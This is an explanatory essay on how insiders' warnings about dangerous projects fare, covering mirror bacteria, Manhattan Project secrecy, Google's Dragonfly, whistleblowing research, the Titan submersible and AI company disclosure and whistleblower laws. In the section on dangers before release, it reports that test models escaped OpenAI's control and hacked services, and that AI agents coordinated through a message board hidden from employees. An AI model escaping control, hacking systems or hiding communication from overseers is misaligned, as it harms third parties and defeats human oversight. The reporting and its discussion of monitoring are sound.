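Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life generally uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, and some biologists hoped to build one, partly to learn how life works. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working toward a mirror cell before she concluded that it was too dangerous.

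In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering a normal defense. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not be able to attack it either. The scientists thought building one was at least ten years away. They argued that nobody should build one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to pay for the work. This put the burden of proof on the builders, just as NASA's usual practice would have required those who wanted to launch Challenger to show that it was safe.

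Scientists in other countries took up the subject of mirror life, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Participants discussed it in February 2025 at a meeting marking fifty years since the Asilomar conference, and further conferences followed in Europe. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said almost everyone now considered mirror life "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

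Agreement on the goal has not settled which research to forbid. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and may lead to better medicines, but research on them also produces knowledge and parts that could be used to build a mirror cell. Ireland therefore found that prevention was proving harder than it sounds. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported that some scientists were still pressing for a ban or tight restrictions in June 2026. In November, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, described a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which might eventually make it easier to catch anyone who ignored a ban.

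Nobody has built a mirror organism, but nobody could have done so in the past two years. The restraint won't be seriously tested until a laboratory gets close to building one.

### Why the biologists did better

The biologists who signed Berg's 1974 letter could stop much of the dangerous work by not doing it, because they ran some of the leading laboratories in the field and the other laboratories depended on the same journals and funders. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could not stop it this way, because the decision belonged to Truman and other scientists were willing to do the work. Nor could Rotblat, who was one of thousands of people on the Manhattan Project, which the Army ran.

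The hydrogen bomb required rare skills, so a joint refusal by the best physicists might have delayed it. But Teller would never have joined them, and a voluntary pause can fail if even one capable team keeps working. When biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, no leading laboratory had a strong enough reason to refuse, because each would lose little by waiting if its competitors also waited.

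Fear of a rival decided the debate over the hydrogen bomb in 1949. It explains less about why the Manhattan Project continued in 1944 after Germany was no longer a rival, though Japan was still fighting and Groves was already thinking about the Soviets. This fear has so far not driven work on mirror life, because a mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it, so a rival having one would be a poor reason to build another. The advisers in 1949 had also argued that the United States did not need a hydrogen bomb to answer a Soviet one, but Truman was not willing to rely on that.

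The size of the request mattered less than one might expect. Berg's group wanted a short pause, while the opponents of mirror life want nobody to build it without first showing that it is safe. Scientists have respected both requests, but in both cases they could carry on with other interesting research in the same field.

In the main cases, how committed the organization already was is a better guide to the outcome than how much time remained. The Boeing engineer asked about the single sensor almost three years before the first crash, and Boeing changed nothing. Google's staff objected to Maven when work was already under way, and Google left the project. At Thiokol, where commitment was heavy, even a request for a short delay failed. The hydrogen bomb is the clearest exception, because the government had committed little to it and still rejected the advice against it. With so few cases,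 all of them famous, this is only a rough pattern.

| Objection | Time before the act | Commitment already made | Size of the request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat's departure, 1944 | Seven months before Hiroshima | Very heavy: factories built, bomber crews in training | Very small: permission to leave | He left and the project continued |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Eight weeks before Hiroshima | Very heavy: targets chosen, bomb nearly ready | Medium: a demonstration first | Rejected |
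| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Three months before Truman's decision, three years before the first full-scale test | Light: studies without a working design | Very large: never build it, or renounce it jointly with the Soviets | Rejected |
| Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | Before most laboratories could do the experiments | Light: a new method and no industry | Small: postpone two kinds of experiment | Held until scientists agreed on precautions |
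| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | About 15 hours before launch | Heavy: shuttle on the pad, schedule under pressure | Small: wait for warmer weather | Overruled |
| Boeing engineer's question about MCAS, 2015 | Almost three years before the first crash | Heavy: airline orders and a promise about pilot training | Small: check the reliance on one sensor | No change until after the crashes |
| Pierson's email to Boeing, 2018 | Under five months before the first crash | Very heavy: 47 planes a month and rising | Medium: pause production | Refused |
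| Google staff on Maven, 2018 | None, as work had begun | Light: a small contract about to expire | Large: leave, and never build technology for warfare | Google left and adopted narrower limits |
| Critics of Instagram for children, 2021 | Unknown, as the product was still in development | Light: nothing launched | Medium: drop one product | Paused and never launched |
| Mirror life warning, 2024 | At least ten years, by the scientists' estimate | Very light: early research | Large: do not build it unless it is shown to be safe | Has held so far, without a real test |
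| Google staff on classified work, 2026 | Days at most | Heavy: clearances obtained, weapons pledge dropped | Large: refuse all such work | Refused |
| AI employees' letter on pacing, 2026 | No single act to prevent | Very heavy: products in wide use, large investments | Large: government support for ways to pace development | Undecided |

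## How does secrecy limit what insiders can judge?

Insiders can object early only if they know what they are working on. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb. The scientists who wrote reports and signed petitions about the bomb's use came from the small minority who knew.

### Groves's rule

Civilian research agencies used compartmentalization in their laboratories before the Army took over the atomic project in 1942. General Groves extended it to almost everything, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Employees could have only the information their jobs required. They worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers split up factory blueprints and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers,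 so that nobody could work out the purpose of the whole from one part.

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, limited each worker to the information needed for their own job. He called this compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people more efficient, because they could not spend time satisfying their curiosity about the rest of the project.

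At Oak Ridge, the project's factories separated the rare, explosive form of uranium from the common one. Many operators at the electromagnetic plant were young women not long out of high school, who watched dials without knowing what the dials measured. Officials gave workers there a plausible but false account of the process and its product. Bill Wilcox, a chemist at the plant, had to call uranium "Tuballoy" under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006).

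Los Alamos was partly exempt from compartmentalization because Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists could not solve hard problems without talking to each other. The laboratory held a weekly colloquium, and Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes their compromise, which let scientists attend but kept technicians out. Contact with people outside the laboratory was still restricted. Censors read the mail, and for much of the war residents could leave the area only in emergencies.

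| Group | What they generally knew | What Groves's rules kept from them |
|---|---|---|
| Most Oak Ridge workers | Their own task | What the factory made |
| Senior staff at Oak Ridge | That they were separating uranium | How the bomb worked and how powerful it would be |
| Chicago scientists | The physics and purpose of the project | Los Alamos's work on the weapon and its schedule |
| Los Alamos scientists | The purpose and design of the bomb | Engineering details and production schedules at other sites |
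| Los Alamos technicians | Their own task | The weekly colloquium |

Some information got past the secrecy rules, as Szilard observed, and the Chicago scientists knew by the summer of 1945 that a usable bomb was nearly ready.

### How compartmentalization weakened dissent

People cannot object to a danger they cannot see. The physicist Richard Feynman describes an example in *Los Alamos From Below*. The staff at Oak Ridge kept getting their uranium measurements wrong, so Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium dissolved in water and learned that they planned to handle the purified material in the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and was sure the plant would never hold that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far more likely to split uranium, so a much smaller amount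 in solution could start a reaction and kill the people nearby.

The plant's engineers could not have warned of the danger, because nobody had told them what made the material dangerous. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, Feynman replied that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how it worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Feynman told this story decades later and may have embellished it, but the physics is right.

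Compartmentalization also keeps people who share doubts from finding each other. Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling anyone why, and Oak Ridge workers who did not know about the bomb could not compare doubts about it. The Chicago scientists were able to organize largely because they worked in one laboratory and knew enough about the bomb to debate it.

Officials who know more can also dismiss an objection without answering it, and insiders who cannot see the evidence cannot tell a good answer from an excuse. Szilard, for example, could not check whatever intelligence was behind Groves's assurance to Byrnes that Russia had no uranium. Still, officials often do know something important, and the Chicago scientists had little information about military plans or Japanese diplomacy.

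Learning more about a project does not always turn people against it. Feynman supervised a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and they were thrilled to be helping to win the war. They had solved three problems in the previous nine months, and they solved nine in the next three months. Feynman credited the explanation, but the group had also gained a more attentive supervisor and started running several problems at once. Scientists at Los Alamos knew the most about the bomb, yet they organized less opposition than those at Chicago did.

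### Project Dragonfly

Google's managers used several of Groves's methods on Project Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would have censored results about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. Google had run a censored service there from 2006 until it pulled out in 2010. In 2016 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a few colleagues began planning a return. The new search engine would have linked people's searches to their phone numbers and relied on data centers in mainland China, which the government could easily access.

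Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly, the company's secret China project, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with anyone outside the project. Senior executives often avoided taking notes. Yonatan Zunger, a veteran engineer, said that teams within Dragonfly could hardly communicate except through the staff of Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China.

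Google normally required legal, privacy and security staff to review every product before launch, and Zunger had the job of writing Dragonfly's privacy review. He recalled that when he explained what the reviewers wanted to examine, Beaumont said, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Zunger's team nevertheless wrote a report warning that Google would become part of China's system of policing and surveillance. He planned to present it to Pichai, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. It took place in June 2017 without Zunger or the security team, because nobody had told them about it. Zunger was already leaving for another job.

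Three other people who had worked on Dragonfly supported Zunger's account anonymously. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept, and Google declined to answer its questions. Caesar Sengupta, another Google executive, wrote on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security". Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, points out that Sengupta said he had worked on Dragonfly but not that he had helped lead it.

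Beaumont also reportedly told the staff that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had met senior Chinese officials and wanted to return to the country. The staff could not check this because they had orders not to raise the project with Brin. Brin later told employees that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press exposed it. Either his memory or Beaumont's reported account was wrong, and the staff could have found out which by talking to him.

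Most Google employees learned of Dragonfly from the press in August 2018. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work.

### Why Dragonfly ended

The decisive objection may have come from Google's privacy team. Engineers had been studying what people in China typed into 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to learn what Dragonfly, the new search engine, would have to block. Google's procedures required the privacy team to review such uses of search data, but the team learned of this one only from the news. Its members confronted Dragonfly's managers, who then had to stop using the data. Engineers switched to Chinese-language searches from countries such as Malaysia and the United States, which were much less useful, and Google moved several groups to other work. Two people familiar with the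 project told The Intercept that the dispute had in effect ended it (*Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation*, 2018).

Google also needed Beijing's approval, and managers had told staff that the trade war between the United States and China was the main barrier to a launch. These obstacles could have delayed Dragonfly even if nobody had leaked it. But the trade war does not explain why Google cut off the data or reassigned the engineers. In December 2018 Pichai told Congress only that there were no plans to launch "right now". The following July, another Google executive told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project.

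The leak probably mattered most, because the other pressures inside Google depended on it. The privacy team already had the right to review the use of search data, but could not exercise it while the data collection was secret.

### Restricted information at AI companies

Frontier AI companies have adopted some similar restrictions, mainly to stop competitors and foreign governments from stealing their work. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting", under which employees may discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of o1, a model developed under the code name Strawberry. Employees working on it had to make sure that a colleague was cleared before mentioning the project.

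According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI tightened security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training its model on ChatGPT's answers. Tenting, which limits information about a project to approved staff, would not have prevented this copying, because it requires only access to the public product. Tenting does protect unpublished methods, but it also prevents safety researchers outside the tent from examining them.

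Employees also have fewer places to compare notes at Google, which closed many of its internal forums after the Maven protest.

### Dangers before a model's release

Much of the risk from an AI model can now arise before its developer releases it. The test models that escaped OpenAI's control in July 2026 hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the models was unreleased, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had never publicly named it. People outside the company could not have known there was anything to worry about.

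OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that the company's AI agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Employees had missed important signs, but this was a different problem from compartmentalization because no manager had hidden the board from them. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its account of the changes it made afterwards.

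OpenAI then widened its monitoring. Automated systems now alert its safety, security and research teams to signs of a serious breach. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This lets more people see a problem and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, though employees still see only what the monitoring detects.

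OpenAI was more open about its next model, Astra. On August 7, weeks before release, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such a model could cause harm by acting without authorization during internal development as well as after release. A review just before launch, like the one Google required for its products, would therefore come too late to address some of the danger.

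### Customers on classified networks

A developer's staff may know even less about what happens to a model once a military customer runs it on a classified network. Google employees gave this as their main reason when they asked the company in April 2026 to refuse all such work. They warned that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", The Next Web reported. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the request, according to SpaceWar.

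Anthropic has said in court that it cannot see how the military uses its models. It was responding to the government's argument that the company, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk, might interfere with its models during a military operation. An Anthropic executive replied that its staff could not log in to change or disable a model and could not see what military users typed, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Updates needed approval from both the government and the cloud provider. In April the company told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and no view of how the military used its models after deployment, Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

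This is a good defense against a charge of sabotage, but it also means that Anthropic's employees could not have checked whether the military was respecting the company's ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

OpenAI says its own Pentagon agreement avoids the problem. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it says that its models will run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that the company operates, and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". If the arrangement works as described, some OpenAI employees can see more than their counterparts at Anthropic could, but colleagues without clearances still have to rely on what those employees tell them.

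### Spies and dangerous knowledge

Some of the scientists who disliked Groves's rules had wanted secrecy themselves. In 1939 refugee physicists in the United States, including Szilard, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research on uranium fission that might help Germany. In 1940 most American scientists agreed to withhold such papers. Szilard's later complaint was about barriers to sharing information within the project, which he said had delayed the bomb by eighteen months.

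The danger from spies was real. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, independently passed on material that helped confirm it. Investigators also caught people leaking information from the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago. They conducted more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), though most of the leaks they traced came from carelessness or ignorance.

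Fuchs and Hall worked in the part of the project where scientists talked most freely, which supports Groves's case for strict limits. But Fuchs needed much of what he stole for his own work, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have left him with valuable secrets. After the war Franck conceded that the Army had been right to be unrelenting about secrecy, but regretted the talent and time it had wasted.

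Leaks can also spread dangerous knowledge to people who are not spies. The US government argued this in 1979, when it obtained a temporary injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. But the writer had compiled the article from public sources, and the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

A stolen AI model could be more immediately useful than stolen bomb plans, because the thief would need computers to run it but no uranium or factories. A company with a model like Astra has good reason to let very few people copy it, but less reason to hide from employees that the model exists, what it is for and how it behaved in safety tests. Employees need that information to judge the danger, and most of it would be of little use to a thief. Some of it could help an attacker, though, since a full account of a hacking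 test might include instructions for an attack.

### Scrutiny without publication

An organization can keep a project secret and still have it scrutinized by giving a few reviewers access to everything relevant to their job. Dragonfly had such reviewers, but the head of the project could allegedly keep them out of meetings, and they could not reach Pichai without an invitation. Such reviewers need a list of all the projects they must examine and somebody to report to who does not run any of them. OpenAI's cleared researchers may have both, but the company's statement on the Pentagon agreement does not explain whom they would tell about a forbidden use or what would happen next. The company says only that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

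Another possibility is to disclose problems confidentially to outsiders. During its tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it was reporting them privately to the software's maintainers so that they could repair the flaws before attackers learned the details. This works well when someone is able and willing to fix the problem. Some AI companies now also give outside evaluators access to confidential material and let them publish conclusions about it.

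Officials can also share secrets with a legislature or regulator. In 1944, when the Manhattan Project needed more money than the Army could quietly supply, officials briefed seven leaders of Congress. In May 1945, Groves and his district engineer showed five members of the House around Oak Ridge for two days. The members had come to ask about waste and left satisfied that the money was well spent. They had heard only from the people who ran the project, and nobody had asked them to consider how the government should use the bomb.

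A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The office must provide a confidential way to submit them. Officials can therefore learn about a danger before the public has heard of the model. But the developers write the assessments, so an official reading one in June 2026 would not have learned about a message board that OpenAI's staff had not yet discovered.

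## How often do internal warnings work, and what do they cost the people who give them?

An employee who sees a danger and has somebody to tell still has to decide whether speaking up is worth it. In the famous cases, the outcomes varied. Thiokol sidelined Roger Boisjoly after the Challenger accident but had to reinstate Allan McDonald when Congress intervened, and Frances Haugen had already left Facebook when she went public. Because famous cases are not a representative sample, researchers have looked for better evidence in surveys, lawsuits and company hotline records.

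### When managers act on a warning

The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli proposed a widely used definition in *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), under which a warning is effective if the organization ends the wrongdoing at least partly because of it, and within a reasonable time. They treated whistleblowing as an attempt by someone with little formal power to influence people who have more. They predicted that it would work better when the employee is credible and hard to replace, the person who receives the complaint has the authority to act on it, and the evidence is convincing. They expected it to fail when the organization depends on the practice being reported. Boeing, for example, depended on its promise to Southwest Airlines that pilots would not need simulator training for the 737 MAX.

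Nobody has a reliable figure for how often warnings succeed. In recent years, clients of NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of employers, have typically found merit in a little under half of the reports they receive. This is only a partial measure of success, because many of those reports concern personnel matters such as a bullying supervisor, and an employer can agree that a complaint is justified without fixing the problem.

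*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, uses NAVEX's data on more than a million reports by employees of American public companies. It compares how heavily each company's staff used the reporting system with the company's later legal troubles. When use was one standard deviation higher, a company had about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid about 20 percent less in settlements. Reports may help managers fix problems before anyone sues. But a well-run company may also both encourage complaints and break fewer laws, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. It does suggest that managers are wrong to take a low number of reports as a good sign.

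A hotline may also receive few reports because it doesn't work. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies for *Paper Versus Practice* (2020) and ran into obstacles to reporting at roughly a fifth of them.

### How common is retaliation?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the source of the most quoted figure on retaliation. The paper traces who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, drawn mostly from securities lawsuits. Of the frauds that the company's own management had not revealed, employees exposed about 17 percent, auditors about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, about 7 percent.

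Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. That percentage is based on a small number of people, all of whom had exposed frauds big enough to end in court, where the company had the most to lose.

Surveys of ordinary employees usually give lower rates of retaliation. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees in 2010. About a third of those who thought their agency had identified them as the source of a report said they had been threatened with reprisal or had suffered it. A team led by the Australian legal scholar A. J. Brown surveyed 7,663 public employees in 118 agencies, and 22 percent of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly.

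The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, has also surveyed employees of private companies. Among Americans who had reported misconduct, 21 percent said in 2013 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79 percent said so in 2020. Retaliation is very unlikely to have become almost four times as common in seven years, so changes in the questions or the sample probably explain much of the rise.

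| Research | Whose experience it covers | Share who reported retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010 | Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds | 82% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | US federal employees identified as the source of a report | About 33%, including threats |
| Brown and colleagues, 2008 | Australian public employees who reported wrongdoing | 22% |
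| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2013 | American employees who reported misconduct | 21% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2020 | American employees who reported misconduct | 79% |

In a 2005 review of 26 samples totaling 18,781 people, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran found that people who took their complaints outside the organization suffered more retaliation than those who complained internally. This does not prove that going outside causes retaliation, because many people go to a regulator only after a manager has ignored or punished them.

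Fear of losing a salary seems to keep people quiet about safety. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when American states made unemployment benefits more generous, employees filed more complaints with OSHA, the workplace safety agency. The change in benefits had nothing to do with how dangerous any particular workplace was, so this is stronger evidence of cause than a survey can provide.

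Money can also encourage people to speak. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are often available, and only 14 percent elsewhere.

### Does research on fraud apply to legal projects?

Fraud is illegal, and an employee can often prove it with a single set of accounts. Somebody has lost money and may sue to recover it. An engineer who thinks a lawful project is too dangerous is usually making a prediction, and may have no broken rule to point to. No court will recover money from a disaster that hasn't happened, so there is no money to pay a reward.

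Near and Miceli's definition of success also fits such disputes badly, because it assumes there is wrongdoing to end. Thiokol's managers did not think they were doing anything wrong when they approved the Challenger launch. If the shuttle had flown safely, the engineers' warning would still have been sound, but researchers would probably have counted it as a false alarm, if they had heard of it at all.

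Fraud researchers have a similar problem, because some frauds are never discovered. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under unusual scrutiny. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this scrutiny to estimate in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) that only a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. No comparable event has allowed anyone to count ignored safety warnings.

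The findings about retaliation probably apply better to warnings of future danger than the findings about success do. A manager can punish an unwelcome prediction as easily as an accusation of fraud, and the employee may have less legal protection. Employees can sometimes get around this weaker protection by showing that the company has lied about a danger, as the states accused Meta of doing after Haugen's disclosures.

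### David Lochridge and the Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company near Seattle, built the submersible Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 meters down. Its hull was a carbon-fiber cylinder with titanium ends. Deep-diving vessels normally have metal hulls and independent certification. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, refused to seek certification, which he thought slowed innovation.

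David Lochridge, a submersible pilot, was OceanGate's director of marine operations. In January 2018 Rush asked him to inspect Titan before the engineers handed it over. His report of January 18 listed more than two dozen problems. Nobody had scanned the finished hull for hidden flaws, and the manufacturer of the viewport had rated it for only 1,300 meters. OceanGate planned to rely on sensors that would listen for cracking during a dive. Lochridge objected that they might warn the pilot only milliseconds before the hull gave way. Rush and other managers argued with him at a long meeting the next day, and the company then fired him.

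Lochridge complained to OSHA in February under a law that protects seamen who report safety violations. OSHA informed the Coast Guard, which had authority over vessels, but its own work on his retaliation claim moved slowly. In July OceanGate sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement and misusing its trade secrets, and he countersued. They settled that autumn, and he withdrew his complaint about ten months after making it, before OSHA had finished its investigation.

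Titan imploded on June 18, 2023, killing Rush and the four other people aboard. In its August 2025 report, the Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation mainly blamed OceanGate's design, testing and maintenance. It also found that the company had used firings and threats of firing to keep employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. The board called the handling of Lochridge's complaint a missed opportunity. OSHA had not investigated in time, and OSHA and the Coast Guard had not coordinated properly. The board thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its *Titanic* dives.

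That is plausible, though Lochridge had inspected an earlier hull, which OceanGate replaced after finding a crack in it in 2019. Tony Nissen, the engineering director when Lochridge was dismissed, testified that he had refused to let Titan go to the *Titanic* that year and that Rush had fired him too. Nissen's objection may have helped delay the expeditions by exposing a problem with that hull, but it did not change how the company tested the next one.

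The National Transportation Safety Board's report of October 2025 partly supports what Lochridge had said about the sensors. They gave much more warning than he had expected, recording a change in the hull after a dive in July 2022, eleven months before the disaster. But relying on them was as dangerous as he had feared, because OceanGate's staff misread the data and kept using the vessel.

Near and Miceli's theory fits the case well. Lochridge had expertise and written evidence, but Rush controlled the company and could not offer dives to the *Titanic* without Titan. OSHA could have helped Lochridge get compensation or his job back, but it had no expertise in submersibles. The Coast Guard had more relevant expertise but did not follow up.

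### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OceanGate used a confidentiality agreement against an employee who had already complained, while OpenAI's exit agreements were meant to prevent criticism. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper's May 2024 report in Vox that departing employees had to promise not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it.

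Departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth. After the threat to employees' shares was reported, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

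On June 4, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws protected them too little because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism and to set up an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked that employees be allowed to go public without retaliation if that process failed, provided they protected trade secrets.

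Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signers accused the company of recklessness but gave few details. The criticism is fair, though people bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly have given many. The letter also asked for protection for warning about risks, which is harder to define than protection for reporting a crime because a company and an employee may honestly disagree about whether a risk is serious enough to justify going public.

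### Whistleblower laws for AI

California was the first state to write protections specifically for employees of frontier AI companies. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even when no law has been broken, so SB 53 partly meets the demand in the 2024 letter.

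The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do this in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A researcher who fears that a chatbot is encouraging suicides would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected legal violations.

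SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, or a programmer who comes across evidence of such a risk by accident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and tell their directors about reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. In the older cases, the burden of proof rarely fell on the employer.

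| Rule | Who is covered | Which risks | Where they can report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Employees of frontier developers who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, United States | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public | Federal agencies, Congress or managers | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
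| Whistleblower Directive and AI Act, European Union | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Applied to the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |

The federal bill would protect more people than SB 53 and stop employers from making them sign away their rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with members of both parties. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

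European law protects a warning about AI only if it reports a breach of the AI Act. That act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can report a failure to do so. The European Commission's AI Office has run a confidential reporting tool since November 2025. An employee may go public if the authorities do not act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. The law probably helps staff in Paris or Dublin much more than those in San Francisco, whose employers can dismiss them under American law.

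### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident in which its test models hacked Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

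OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not say what the three had done.

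Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes a later *Wall Street Journal* report with more details about the investigation. The investigation began after a September article about OpenAI's Astra model, whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The staff reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group.

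The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and deny being the source of the article. In a letter published on October 8, they wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also warned that such abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company.

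Each of them reported a different official reason. Korbak said the head of safety had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni said the reason given was that he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organizations.

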